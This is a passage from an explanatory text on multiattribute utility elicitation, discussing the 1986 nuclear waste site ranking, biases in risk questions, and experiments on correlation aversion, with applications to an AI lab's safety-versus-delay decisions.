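This indifference, and similar answers about deaths and costs, justified an additive function. As a check, the analysts asked the managers separately how many worker deaths were as bad as one public death, and how much money each kind of death was worth. The managers judged one public death to be as bad as four worker deaths, which was consistent with their valuing a public death at $4 million and a worker death at $1 million. These answers are good evidence of how the managers regarded tens of deaths in a large public project, but little evidence of how they, or anyone else, would regard gambles involving millions of deaths.

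Yucca Mountain in Nevada ranked first and Hanford in Washington State last. The department used separate attributes for radioactive leaks over the 100,000 years after the store was sealed, but all five sites scored between 99.76 and 99.99 out of 100 for that period. The ranking therefore depended on the period before sealing, unless almost all the weight went to the period after it.

The order of the sites stayed the same under every reasonable change that the analysts made to the managers' values. It did not change when they multiplied the value of preventing a death by 25, or when they added risk aversion, even in a test in which everything at a site might go badly together. In that test, an even chance of impacts equivalent to $5 billion or $20 billion was as bad as a certain $15 billion, compared with $12.5 billion for a risk-neutral person. This strong risk aversion added about $320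 million to Yucca Mountain's equivalent cost and $680 million to Hanford's, which widened the gap between them.

Risk attitude can matter more in other problems. Thurston and Tian tested their program for choosing truck bumpers on two designer profiles built for that purpose. It recommended a plain steel bumper for a typical, risk-averse designer, but added a plastic cover and a foam shock absorber for one with much less risk aversion. The second designer's utility function gave the plain bumper a score of 0.64 and the alternative 0.80. No manufacturer changed a bumper because of these results.

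### The dispute over the waste-site ranking

On 28 May 1986, Energy Secretary John Herrington announced that the president had approved studies of Yucca Mountain, Deaf Smith County and Hanford, according to ExchangeMonitor's *WA, NV, TX Selected for 1st HLW Repository* (1986). Herrington's department had ranked these sites first, third and fifth.

| Site | Rock | All impacts, as an equivalent cost | Impacts other than cost | Chosen |
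|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yucca Mountain, Nevada | Tuff | $9.05 billion | $154 million | Yes |
| Richton Dome, Mississippi | Salt | $10.17 billion | $203 million | No |
| Deaf Smith County, Texas | Salt | $10.81 billion | $193 million | Yes |
| Davis Canyon, Utah | Salt | $11.94 billion | $300 million | No |
| Hanford, Washington | Basalt | $14.49 billion | $142 million | Yes |

The Department of Energy's *Recommendation by the Secretary of Energy of Candidate Sites for Site Characterization* (1986) gives his reasons. Costs dominated the ranking, although the official siting guidelines put them among the least important considerations and the estimates were still very rough. Without costs, the three chosen sites ranked highest, with Hanford first. They also covered three types of rock, in case sites in one type shared a flaw. The department cited a National Academy of Sciences board that had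 reviewed the analysis and thought the method's main use was "to illuminate the factors involved in a decision", not to make it.

Some of this reasoning is sound. The analysts had evaluated each site separately, and they warned in the foreword that the three best sites might not make the best set. Two of the top three were salt sites, so a concern for variety could justify replacing one of them. The department was also only choosing sites to study, and the studies would cost about the same everywhere. It could still reject Hanford later if building there proved too expensive.

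The argument for ignoring costs is weaker. The department's analysts had explained that calling one attribute more important than another is meaningless without stating the ranges. The managers had already said how much money each kind of harm was worth, so leaving out costs amounted to overruling them. The effect is clearest in the choice between the two leading salt sites, Deaf Smith and Richton Dome. Deaf Smith's advantage in harms other than cost was equivalent to $10 million, but it would cost $650 million more. Preferring Deaf Smith therefore requires valuing the other harms about 65 times as highly as the managers did. Variety of rock can't explain that preference, because both sites were salt.

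If the Secretary thought the managers' trade-offs were wrong, he could have stated his own and let the analysts calculate the result. The public could then have seen how his values differed from the managers'. A lab's board could face the same problem if it dislikes the result of its chief executive's interview, so it would help to agree beforehand on which considerations the utility function leaves out and who may change the trade-offs.

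Critics also questioned the scales and the options. *Analysis of MUA Decision Methodology*, a later re-examination with more quantitative scales, found that factors besides construction cost influenced the ranking. Interviews about trade-offs also can't fix a list of options that omits the one people want. In the National Academies' *Understanding Risk*, a committee noted that the government spent billions of dollars assessing permanent disposal at Yucca Mountain, although many people thought it should have studied temporary storage and debated whether a permanent solution was needed.

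Congress ended the competition in 1987 by telling the department to study only Yucca Mountain. The department used the method again in the 1990s to compare thirteen ways of disposing of surplus plutonium from nuclear weapons. *A multiattribute utility analysis of alternatives for the disposition of surplus weapons-grade plutonium* (1998) describes that comparison.

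## Errors and gaps in the answers

The ranking of the waste sites stayed the same under every reasonable change to the managers' values. The chief executive's choice between programmes A and B is less robust because their utilities differ by only 0.01. A small distortion in her answers could reverse the choice, and experiments have found large distortions.

### When two kinds of question disagree

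People answer certainty-equivalent questions with a sure outcome and probability-equivalent questions with a probability. In theory, both lead to the same utilities. Hershey and Schoemaker (1985), in *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement*, tested this by asking people one kind of question and later a related question of the other kind, in both orders and with both gains and losses. The answers were seriously inconsistent in all four experiments.

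Their explanation is that a probability question changes what people regard as a loss. Suppose the interviewer offers the executive either seven certain incidents or a gamble between none and ten. She may start to think of the seven as something she already has, so that ten would be a loss and none a gain. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman estimated in 1992 that a typical person gives a loss 2.25 times the weight of an equal gain. If the executive does this, and her true utility for seven incidents is 0.442, she will be indifferent when

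p · (1 − 0.442) = 2.25 · (1 − p) · 0.442,

which gives p ≈ 0.64. The analyst would record a utility of 0.64 instead of 0.44 and overestimate her aversion to gambling.

The gap can be just as large when people judge health. In *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement under Risk*, Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues (2005) asked 65 economics students five kinds of question, in sessions at least a week apart. One kind, the probability-equivalent question, compared living in poor health for certain with a gamble between full health and death. Another, the lottery-equivalent question, compared two uncertain options. The table shows the median utilities, with full health at 1 and death at 0.

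| Years of life | Milder condition, one option certain | Milder condition, both uncertain | Worse condition, one option certain | Worse condition, both uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| 24 | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| 38 | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.37 |

The form of the question also affected a test of independence. If health and length of life combine multiplicatively, the utility of a condition should not depend on the number of years. The measured utility rose with the number of years when one option was certain, but did not change significantly when both were uncertain. An interviewer could therefore reject the multiplicative form simply because of how she asked the question.

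*An Empirical Examination of Multiple Objective Risk Attitudes* (Klimack, Kloeber and colleagues, 2015) reports a later experiment on a decision with several attributes, none of them money. Certainty and probability questions gave similar results, unlike in earlier work on economic decisions. The absence of money can't fully explain the difference, since the Spanish students gave conflicting answers about health. An analyst can't tell beforehand whether a particular executive will be consistent, so it is worth asking her both kinds of question.

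### Utility curves that bend both ways

Klimack and colleagues also compared each person's value function, which measures strength of preference between sure outcomes, with the utility function elicited from gambles. The two functions differed. The researchers tried five families of curves for converting value into utility, and an S-shaped curve worked best. Such a curve normally means that a person seeks risk among bad outcomes and avoids it among good ones. *Risk Preferences for Gains and Losses in Multiple Objective Decision Making*, by Fischer, Kamlet and colleagues, cites an earlier study in which managers showed a similar reversal between losses and gains. Neither the additive nor the multiplicative function can represent this reversal.

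The analyst fitted the executive's exponential curve for incidents to a single answer, and the curve bends only one way. Two more questions would test it: how many certain incidents would be as bad as an even chance of none or five, and how many would be as bad as an even chance of five or ten? The curve predicts answers of 2.9 and 7.9. If she answers less than 7.5 to the second question, she is risk-seeking when things are already going badly, and the analyst needs a more flexible curve.

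The extra questions about gambles take time. Klimack (2002), in *Robustness of Multiple Objective Decision Analysis Preference Functions*, studied military decisions and found that the gap between value and utility was significantly larger than the error in eliciting them. He proposed working out where this gap could affect the decision and asking the extra questions only there.

### Distorted probabilities

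People also depart from expected utility theory in how they treat probabilities. The best-known example comes from Maurice Allais, and Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, note that researchers still use it as a benchmark for testing theories of risk. People first choose between $1 million for certain and a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. They then choose between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. Most take the certain million in the first choice and the chance of $5 million in the second. With the utility of nothing set at zero, the first choice implies that

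0.11 · u($1 million) > 0.10 · u($5 million),

and the second implies the opposite. No utility function fits both.

Prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky developed to describe how people actually choose, explains this by replacing each probability p with a weight:

w(p) = p^γ / [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ).

Tversky and Kahneman's median estimates of γ were 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. At 0.69, a 1% chance of a loss gets a weight of about 4%. People give too much weight to probabilities below a point somewhere between 30% and 40%, and too little to those above it.

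An analyst can use these estimates to correct a probability-equivalent answer. If the respondent treats the sure outcome as her reference point, the formula that Bleichrodt and colleagues use is

corrected utility = w⁺(p) / [w⁺(p) + 2.25 · w⁻(1 − p)],

where w⁺ is the weight for gains and w⁻ the weight for losses. The executive's answers of 70% and 50% for the scaling constants become 0.42 and 0.29. If the curves for incidents and delay stay the same, programme B now scores 0.80 and A only 0.77.

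The correction also reverses her apparent attitude to correlation. Her original constants added up to 1.2, which implied correlation aversion, but the corrected ones add up to 0.71, which implies the opposite. Loss aversion raises every constant elicited this way, so it can make people seem correlation-averse when they are not. However, when the interviewer offered her both tosses, the executive chose the mixed one over the all-or-nothing one, which suggests she is correlation-averse. Average corrections from other people may not fit her, so her direct choice between the tosses is an important check.

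The evidence for such corrections is mixed. Bleichrodt and colleagues compared their five methods in pairs, making ten comparisons for each condition and length of life. Under expected utility theory, six to nine of the ten pairs differed significantly, and four to seven still did after correction with Tversky and Kahneman's estimates. Only one to four pairs differed when the researchers used parameters fitted to their own data, but they had chosen those parameters to make the methods agree.

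Andreoni and Sprenger (2011), in *Uncertainty Equivalents*, doubt that probability weighting is the cause. In their experiment, expected utility theory fit choices well when outcomes were far from certain, but failed near certainty for about 40% of subjects. A direct preference for certainty explained this more simply than prospect theory did. If they are right, the better remedy is the lottery-equivalent question, which McCord and de Neufville introduced in *Lottery Equivalents*. The Spanish results partly support this, because the two methods without a sure option gave similar utilities under the assumption that each extra year of life was worth the same, though not when that value was allowed to change.

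Correcting an answer also assumes that it was a mistake. An executive who sees the contradiction in Allais's example might change her mind, and then the analyst should use her revised answers. But she might instead insist that certainty is worth something extra. No ordinary utility function represents that view, so correcting her answers would replace her attitude with one she rejects. In an interview, it seems best to use mainly lottery-equivalent questions and to apply the prospect theory correction only to test how much the result could change.

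### Ranges and split attributes

Weights cause a different problem, because the correct weight depends on the range. Suppose an additive function gives incidents a weight of 0.6 over a range of 0 to 10, and delay a weight of 0.4 over a range of 0 to 12 months. If both curves are straight lines, one incident is as bad as 1.8 months of delay. If the analyst then extends the range of delay to 24 months, the weights should change to about 0.43 for incidents and 0.57 for delay to keep the same trade-off. If the executive repeats "60 to 40" because incidents feel more important, one incident becomes as bad as 3.6 months of delay. Rüdiger von Nitzsch and Martin Weber reported in 1993 that people adjust their weights too little when the range changes.

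The weights also depend on how the analyst divides the attributes. An executive might give incidents 60 of 100 points and delay 40. If the analyst then splits delay into lost revenue and late benefits for users, the executive might give incidents 40 points and the other two 30 each, which raises the total for delay to 60. Weber, Franz Eisenführ and Detlof von Winterfeldt found in 1988 that an attribute gained weight when they divided it into parts.

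Asking about specific changes gives some protection against both errors. The executive's constants came from questions about going from ten incidents to none and from twelve months of delay to none, so each question included the range. The Energy Department divided deaths into eight attributes but derived the weights from a stated amount of money per death, so the split could not inflate them. An analyst who has to split an attribute can also ask about all its parts together and check whether that answer agrees with the answers for the separate parts.

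### Catastrophes outside anyone's experience

These problems are much worse for extremely unlikely outcomes. With Tversky and Kahneman's γ for losses, people would treat a one-in-a-million chance like 72 in a million. With a γ of 0.8, which Bleichrodt and colleagues fitted to answers about the milder condition, they would treat it like 16 in a million. Clatterbuck and colleagues note that other people ignore very small probabilities altogether, which amounts to a weight of zero. The Spanish students' median answers to questions about probability were between 13% and 72%, so they give little evidence about the right weight for a rare catastrophe.

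Accurate answers are also harder to give when extinction is the worst level. The question about a year's delay then becomes, in effect, "What chance of extinction would you accept to avoid the delay?" Answers of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million give the delay nearly identical utilities, 0.9999 and 0.999999, but the second implies that extinction is a hundred times worse relative to the delay. Someone who means 99.9999% (a one-in-a-million chance of extinction) can easily answer several percentage points too low but can't answer noticeably too high, so averaging repeated answers would understate how bad they consider extinction.

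Nobody can check an answer about extinction against experience. People know roughly what they would pay to shorten a commute, but an executive asked about billions of deaths may not have had a preference before the question. She may then construct one from whatever comes to mind, such as the last number mentioned or a familiar safety limit. *Robust decision analysis under severe uncertainty and ambiguous tradeoffs* (Sahlin, Troffaes and Edsman, 2021) gives unfamiliar outcomes as one reason why decision-makers have incomplete preferences. A constructed answer may still be useful if it stays much the same after discussion and when the question is reworded, but a single number from one question is very weak evidence of what she prefers.

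Interview questions also state the probabilities, but nobody knows the real probability of an AI catastrophe. Some people dislike not knowing the probabilities, an attitude called ambiguity aversion. An executive with this attitude might refuse to launch a model because her safety team can't agree on the risk, and the utility function estimated from her answers would not predict that refusal, even if all her answers were consistent.

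### Repeating questions and modelling error

Repeating a question helps detect errors only if its form changes. In *Changing the Probability versus Changing the Reward*, Bruner (2009) found substantial inconsistency between two question formats but very little within either one. An executive who answers the same question the same way twice may therefore be repeating the same distortion.

Large differences between formats are common in experiments with money. In *A Theoretical and Experimental Appraisal of Five Risk Elicitation Methods*, Crosetto and Filippin (2013) report that up to 58% of subjects in a study by Bruner showed different risk preferences in different tasks. In another study they review, almost half the subjects switched between avoiding risk and seeking it. They suspect some of this inconsistency arises because people who do several tasks hedge across them. To rule that out,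 they gave each person only one of five tasks, but average risk aversion still varied greatly between tasks.

Analysts can treat the remaining variation as random error. *A Measurement Error Approach for Modeling Consumer Risk Preference* (1985) shows how to derive a probability distribution for a person's utility function, and from it the probability that they would choose each option. In the running example, programme A is better than B only if the scaling constant for delay is below about 0.54. Suppose the executive's answers suggest a constant of 0.50, and the error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05. If everything else is exact, the probability that A is better is about 79%.

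This approach works best when errors cancel out. A distortion that shifts every answer in the same direction does not average out, and Hershey and Schoemaker showed that even random errors can bias a utility function when each answer is used in later calculations. If answers keep differing between question formats, it is more honest to record a range.

### Deciding with a range of answers

Suppose the executive's constant for incidents is 0.7, but her answers show only that the constant for delay, k₂, lies between 0.4 and 0.6. She prefers ten incidents on time to a gamble with a 40% chance of the best outcome and otherwise the worst, and prefers the gamble when the chance is 60%. Her utility function is

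u = 0.7u₁ + k₂u₂ + (0.3 − k₂)u₁u₂.

With the same curves as before, the expected utilities are

A: 0.853 + 0.035k₂

B: 0.721 + 0.279k₂.

They are equal when k₂ = 0.132 / 0.244 ≈ 0.54.

| k₂ | Programme A | Programme B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.867 | 0.833 | A |
| 0.50 | 0.870 | 0.860 | A |
| 0.54 | 0.872 | 0.872 | Equal |
| 0.60 | 0.874 | 0.888 | B |

An incomplete interview can establish a person's attitude to risk even if it leaves the choice of programme open, as hers does. The two constants add up to more than 1 throughout the range, so the interaction constant K is negative, between −0.36 and −0.71. Every utility function that fits her answers is therefore correlation-averse.

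If one option had been better at every value of k₂, the analyst could have recommended it and ended the interview. The analyst has to compare both options at the same value of k₂. For example, if k₂ lay between 0.40 and 0.53, A's utility would range from 0.867 to 0.871 and B's from 0.833 to 0.869. These ranges overlap, but A is better at every value of k₂ between 0.40 and 0.53.

Wu and colleagues keep every utility function consistent with the answers, and each new comparison between lotteries rules out some of them. When neither option is better under all the remaining functions, one rule, which they use, is to find each option's lowest utility across those functions and choose the option for which it is highest. In the example, the lowest utility is 0.867 for A and 0.833 for B, so A is the choice under this rule.

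*Preference elicitation and robust optimization with multi-attribute quasi-concave choice functions* (Haskell, Huang and Xu, 2018) uses a variant that measures each option against a benchmark. It applies the variant to a homeland security budget and suggests it for groups that can't agree. But the choice of benchmark can decide the result. If the lab's current plan is B, switching to A could lower utility by 0.015, while staying with B changes nothing, so the rule recommends B. If the current plan is A, the rule recommends A, so a lab that adopts it will tend to keep its current plan.

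Neither recommendation shows the lab's attitude to risk. The caution in both rules is a response to not knowing the executive's values, which is different from caution about incidents. Asking another question is usually better than relying on either rule.

### Choosing the next question

The most useful question is one whose answer could change the decision. Here, the interviewer can ask the executive to choose between two plans:

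- Plan one causes ten incidents, with an even chance of no delay or a twelve-month delay.
- Plan two has a 27% chance of no incidents and no delay, and otherwise causes ten incidents and a twelve-month delay.

Plan one has a utility of k₂/2 and plan two has a utility of 0.27. If she prefers plan one, k₂ is above 0.54 and she should choose programme B. If she prefers plan two, she should choose programme A. Both plans are uncertain, so a special preference for certainty can't distort her answer.

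The choice between the programmes can be checked without gambles by using the earlier question about how many incidents on time would be as bad as one incident with a four-month delay. Programme B is as bad as 4.26 incidents on time for any value of k₂, so an answer of five or more supports B and an answer of four or fewer supports A. If the answer is between four and five, the programmes are too close to separate with this interview.

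The best question is harder to find when there are more attributes and options. Ha and Haddawy describe a program that discards options that are worse than another on every attribute, then asks the user for a trade-off, and repeats both steps until the user is satisfied with the remaining options. Their method assumes an additive function. They point out that learning one scaling constant alone usually eliminates few options, whereas learning the ratio of two constants lets the program merge two attributes into one. The program chooses the pair based on how the remaining options' rankings on different attributes correlate. They tried the program on the treatment of blood clots in deep veins.

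### The crayfish in Sweden

Sahlin and colleagues applied a set of utility functions to a real environmental problem. In November 2012, people found marbled crayfish, an invasive species that reproduces by cloning, in a Swedish waterway. They removed twelve, and trial fishing the next summer caught none. Managers still had to decide whether to act in case some had survived.

The researchers compared six options on biological damage, its duration, feasibility and cost. One crayfish expert, who was also a co-author, compared outcomes with lotteries but gave bounds instead of exact indifference points. For example, he preferred an outcome with greater biological damage to a lottery with a 40% chance of the reference outcome and a 60% chance of a much less feasible project. He preferred the lottery when the chance of the reference outcome rose to 65%. His utility for the outcome with greater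 damage was therefore between 0.40 and 0.65, on a scale where the less feasible project is 0 and the reference outcome is 1.

The beliefs were also ranges, from 10% to 90% for the prior probability that crayfish were still present and from 10% to 50% for the chance of detecting them. The researchers first discarded any option whose highest possible expected utility was below another option's lowest. This ruled out using a biocide and raising the water's pH. They then repeated the comparison at each extreme combination of the two probabilities, which also ruled out draining and dredging.

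| Option | Chance of eradicating any crayfish present | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing except inform the public | 0% | Kept |
| Remove crayfish by fishing | 5–25% | Kept, best worst case |
| Drain the water and remove crayfish by hand | 30–50% | Kept |
| Drain, dredge and sieve | 40–70% | Discarded |
| Drain and use a biocide | 100% | Discarded |
| Drain, raise the pH and remove crayfish by hand | 70–80% | Discarded |

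The analysis could not rule out doing nothing, which the managers had chosen, although fishing had the best worst case. It discarded the most effective treatment, among others, because that treatment was damaging and difficult. That result depends on an additive utility function, which the researchers assumed for simplicity and did not test. The bounds covered uncertainty about the expert's weights but not about the form of his utility function. He also found the lotteries difficult, even with written explanations. An AI lab using this method would have to test independence first, or include utility functions with different interactions in the set.

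## Experiments on gambles over several attributes

The crayfish analysis assumed an additive utility function. Detlof von Winterfeldt had tested this kind of assumption in 1980 with petrol and ground beef. Andersen and colleagues describe a typical choice in which the all-or-nothing toss gave either 16 gallons of petrol and ten pounds of beef or nothing, and the mixed toss gave either the petrol or the beef. Of the 18 subjects, 16 were correlation-averse, meaning they preferred the mixed toss.

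Von Winterfeldt asked his subjects to state a preference between lotteries, rate each one from 0 to 100, and name the most they would pay for it, up to $20. Apparently only the prices had real consequences. The methods sometimes gave conflicting rankings, and some subjects valued a smaller bundle above a larger one. A more serious concern is that petrol and beef both save people money, so anyone who dislikes gambling with money might prefer the mixed toss for that reason alone. His finding that correlation aversion was unrelated to risk aversion over either good counts against this explanation.

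### Three tasks for three unknowns

Andersen and colleagues ran a much larger experiment in autumn 2009 with 413 people, a representative sample of Danish adults. Their attributes were payments at two dates, and the utility function described earlier can be written as

U = [D₁u(x₁) + D₂u(x₂)]^(1−η) / (1 − η), with u(x) = x^(1−r) / (1 − r).

Here x₁ and x₂ are the two payments, and D₁ and D₂ shrink later payments according to a yearly discount rate. The parameter r measures aversion to gambles on a single payment, and η measures correlation aversion. Each subject made 120 choices, divided among three tasks:

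- **Gambles today.** Subjects chose between lotteries that paid out immediately.
- **Waiting.** They chose between a smaller, earlier payment and a larger, later one, both certain.
- **Gambles over two dates.** One option paid a large sum on one date and a small sum on the other. The other option paid large sums on both dates or small sums on both.

In one version of the third task, the sums were 3,850 kroner (nearly $800 at the time) and 100 kroner. The chance of two large payments rose from 10% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. At 100%, the option with two large payments was plainly better, so that choice served as a check on whether subjects were paying attention.

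No two of these tasks are enough. Suppose someone finds 1,000 kroner today as good as 1,200 kroner in a year. If r = 0, each extra krone is worth the same to them, and their discount rate is 20%. If r = 0.35, the extra 200 kroner are worth less, and the rate is only 12.6%. The analyst needs the gambles paid today to estimate r and so choose between these rates.

The same problem affects η. Suppose someone switches to the all-or-nothing option when the chance of two large payments reaches 58%. A correlation-neutral person would switch at 50%. Ignoring discounting, switching at 58% implies that η is 0.25 if r = 0, but 0.32 if r = 0.35. Andersen and colleagues therefore estimated all the parameters together, by finding the values that made the 49,560 observed choices most likely. They allowed for random mistakes in every task. Joint estimation also carries uncertainty about r into the estimates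 of the discount rate and η, which would look too precise if r were fixed first.

| | Main estimates | Correlation aversion assumed away | Probability weighting allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk aversion within a date (r) | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| Yearly discount rate | 11.4% | 7.7% | 9.3% |
| Correlation aversion (η) | 0.32 | 0 | 0.47 |

The 95% confidence interval for η in the main model runs from 0.23 to 0.40, so the additive model fits these choices poorly. The middle column shows that using the additive model anyway produces a higher r and a lower discount rate, because the correlation aversion is still in the data. The additive model can also misidentify who is cautious. It estimated that women were significantly more risk-averse than men, but the full model found no significant difference in r and an η that was 0.25 higher for women.

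A lottery with an even chance of paying 3,850 kroner on both dates or 100 kroner on both pays 3,950 kroner in total on average. The estimates, including an η of 0.32, imply that a typical subject would give up 1,522 kroner of this for two equal, certain payments. If η were zero and r unchanged, the figure would be 910 kroner. Correlation aversion therefore accounts for 612 kroner, or two-fifths of the risk premium. A lab that measured attitudes to incidents and to delay separately, then added the results, could miss an effect of similar importance.

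The evidence for correlation aversion is stronger than the evidence for its size. Correlation aversion still appeared under different models of discounting and, as the table shows, under a model in which people distort probabilities. But when Andersen and colleagues replaced the formula for η with a more flexible one, the discount rate fell to 1.3%, and their coefficient of correlation aversion for two small payments became tens of times larger. Under the original formula, the premium would still be 39% of the average if every payment were a million times larger. This is because the researchers chose a function with that property, and the experiment in Denmark did not test stakes that large.

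### Donating to risky aid projects

Payments at two dates are both money, whereas a safety budget buys different kinds of benefit, mostly for other people. The closest experiment to this is reported in *Are risks over multiple attributes traded off?* by Gangadharan, Harrison and Leroux (2019), who worked with an aid organisation and had subjects decide on donations to projects with uncertain results. Andersen and colleagues describe the attributes in an earlier version as access to water for basic needs and improvements in sanitation.

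Subjects were generally correlation-averse and treated the aid outcomes as substitutes, so an improvement in one was worth less to them when the other was already good. Their attitudes to gambles on a single outcome also differed significantly between money and aid. An executive's record with financial risks may therefore be weak evidence of how she regards gambles on incidents.

Experts and aid agencies, by contrast, tend to stress that aid outcomes are complements. Andersen and colleagues suggest that such projects would better suit correlation-loving donors, and that measuring donors' preferences could help match them with agencies. This treats the disagreement as one about preferences, but it could also be about facts. An agency might think that clean water prevents little disease where sanitation is bad. If donors and agencies care only about disease, they could have the same utility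 function but disagree about what the projects achieve.

The same confusion could arise inside a lab. A security team might argue that testing a model for dangerous capabilities is pointless if thieves can easily copy it, while the board prefers to be sure of getting at least one of good testing and good security. Before concluding that the board is more correlation-averse than the team, an analyst should ask both to compare outcomes measured in incidents and months of delay that already account for the effects of testing and security.

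### Whose money is at stake

The aid donors were much less risk averse when they spent their own money than when they spent someone else's. If this applied to AI safety, officials spending public funds might be more cautious than founders spending their own, but other experiments give reason to doubt this.

Chakravarty, Harrison and colleagues (2005), in *Are You Risk Averse Over Other People's Money?*, found that people tended to be less risk-averse when deciding for an anonymous stranger than for themselves. In that study, "someone else's money" meant money the stranger would receive. In the aid experiment, it meant money someone else had supplied, and the intended beneficiaries were always people in developing countries. A lab's decision combines both situations, because investors supply much of the money and the public bears much of the harm.

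People can also use risk as an excuse. Exley (2015) had participants value risky payoffs for themselves and for a charity. They treated the two kinds of risk very similarly unless they had to choose between themselves and the charity. Having to choose made them more averse to the charity's risk and less averse to their own, so they chose money for themselves more often. Such excuses would make donors look more cautious with their own money, the opposite of what Gangadharan and colleagues found, so they can't explain the aid result.

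A lab executive's reluctance to spend money could distort a measurement of her attitude to risk. If she says that a safety programme is too uncertain to fund, she may dislike the uncertainty, or she may dislike paying. A simple check is to ask her to choose between two uncertain safety programmes with the same cost, and then between one of them and keeping the money. If uncertainty bothers her only in the second choice, that choice is poor evidence of her attitude to gambles on safety.

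### Gains and losses

Incidents and delay are both harms, but most of these experiments offered people gains. Attema, L'haridon and van de Kuilen (2019), in *Measuring Multivariate Risk Preferences in the Health Domain*, tested both gains and losses. They asked 98 subjects at a Dutch university to imagine having €240,000 and 40 more years to live. In one choice, subjects could take a coin toss between gaining €44,000 and gaining seven years, or a toss between gaining both and gaining neither. Other choices involved losses, such as a toss between losing €18,000 and losing five years, or a toss between losing both and losing neither. Subjects made three choices of each type, not counting a few repeats.

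| Share of choices showing | Gains | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| Risk aversion over wealth | 81% | 48% |
| Risk aversion over length of life | 88% | 47% |
| Correlation aversion | 77% | 32% |

With losses, most people preferred the gamble that might leave them with both losses. It was also the only option that might leave them with neither, which may be why they preferred it. Their attitudes to losing only wealth or only years would not have predicted this, because those were close to neutral on average.

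The stakes were imaginary, and subjects gave the same answer to repeated questions only 77% of the time. They were less consistent for losses than for gains. But random answers would push the shares towards 50%, so they don't explain a share of 32%. A utility function could fit the reversal only if wealth and longevity changed from substitutes to complements at about €240,000 and 40 years, the starting point the researchers happened to choose. It is more plausible that people judged the outcomes as changes from that starting point.

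This complicates the interpretation of the chief executive's interview, because the tosses she compared involved losses of ten incidents and a twelve-month delay. She preferred the mixed toss, unlike most of Attema and colleagues' subjects when they faced losses. An analyst should repeat the question in terms of incidents prevented and months saved from the worst case. The final outcomes would be identical, so her answer should not change. If it does, the sign of the interaction constant, K, is not stable, and the analyst should keep utility functions with either sign in the set of possibilities.

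Unlike von Winterfeldt, Attema and colleagues found that people who were risk-averse about wealth or longevity were more often correlation-averse, and risk-seeking people were more often correlation-loving.

Attitudes to these gambles also depend on which attributes are involved. Attema and colleagues note that earlier studies of longevity and chronic illness generally found the opposite attitude. People preferred a gamble between a long life without pain and a short life with pain to one between a long life with pain and a short life without it, because extra years are worth more without pain. A lab might similarly value a fast launch only if the product is safe, as the start-up in the earlier example did.

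### Subjects who seem not to care

An average can also hide people who don't respond to correlation at all. Rohde and Yu (2022), in *Intertemporal Correlation Aversion*, tested for this with 256 students in Rotterdam. Each student valued three versions of a lottery that paid €5 or €10 on each of two dates. The two payments were always equal in the first version, always different in the second, and independent in the third. Students compared each version with a list of guaranteed amounts payable that day, and the point at which they switched between the lottery and the guaranteed amount gave its value.

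This method needs no formula for utility and avoids showing people the mixed and all-or-nothing gambles side by side, which might exaggerate the difference. On average, students still valued the opposite payments most and the identical payments least. The gap was 6–8% of the value of the independent payments. But 34–38% of students were neutral to correlation, depending on which versions Rohde and Yu compared, and 12–17% were correlation-loving. Andersen and colleagues had estimated that about 5% of Danes were neutral or correlation-loving, but they predicted that share from their fitted model rather than counting individual answers.

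In *Experiments on bivariate risk preferences*, Ebert and van de Kuilen (2015) paired money with waiting time and with another person's money. The pairing with waiting time is especially relevant to a delayed launch. Rohde and Yu report that in a later paper by the same researchers, subjects made the correlation-averse choice 1.92 times out of three on average, compared with 1.5 for random answers. Subjects could not say that they were indifferent, so those who didn't care about correlation still had to choose one of the two options.

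Rohde and Yu also report that 58–68% of their students violated expected utility theory. The test is simple. If the payments are independent, each of the four combinations of €5 and €10 has a 25% chance, so

expected utility (independent) = ½ · expected utility (identical) + ½ · expected utility (opposite).

The independent payments must therefore lie halfway between the other two versions, just as the established company's 0.55 lay halfway between 0.50 and 0.60. Someone who prefers independent payments to identical ones must also prefer opposite payments to independent ones. Most students' answers did not fit this pattern.

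The list rose from €1 to €20 in €1 steps, which may explain some of these violations because the steps were about as large as the average effect being measured. Suppose a student values the opposite, independent and identical payments at €12.60, €12.25 and €11.90. The two higher values both fall between €12 and €13, so the student seems indifferent between opposite and independent payments while preferring independent to identical ones. This would count as a violation, even though the student's actual values fit the theory. The €1 steps could also make mildly correlation-averse students look neutral.

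Random mistakes would have a similar effect. A student who happens to overvalue the independent payments can prefer them to both the identical and the opposite ones. Students who dislike identical payments would then also tend to dislike opposite ones, as Rohde and Yu found. Their results are good evidence that people vary, but weaker evidence that most people violate expected utility theory. The Danish data are better evidence of a violation, because a model with probability weighting fitted them significantly better than expected utility theory did.

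Half the students read descriptions that dealt with each date separately, and half read descriptions of each complete pair of payments. The separate descriptions made students more averse to risk in general but didn't change their correlation aversion. Correlation aversion also didn't depend on whether students learned the result immediately or when the money arrived. An interviewer can therefore worry less about these details than about whether the outcomes sound like gains or losses.

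Subjects may treat correlation between different people's outcomes differently from correlation between outcomes at different dates. Rohde and Yu mention an earlier experiment in which subjects preferred different people's risks to be independent, rather than having everyone win or lose together or having one person win when another lost. A utility function that depends only on who receives what in the end can't represent that preference. Diamond's objection about fairness raises a similar problem for a regulator.

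### Risk attitudes beyond risk aversion

Measures of risk aversion often predict real behaviour poorly. Schneider and Sutter (2026) suggest in *Risk Preferences and Field Behavior* that researchers may have been measuring the wrong aspect of risk preferences, and they emphasise prudence and temperance instead. These are attitudes to features of a gamble other than its average and spread. A prudent person dislikes gambles with a long tail of bad outcomes, and a temperate person dislikes gambles with extreme outcomes on both sides.

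Prudence is particularly relevant to AI safety, because the main fear is of a rare disaster. Consider two plans:

- Plan C has a 20% chance of nine incidents and an 80% chance of four.
- Plan D has a 20% chance of one incident and an 80% chance of six.

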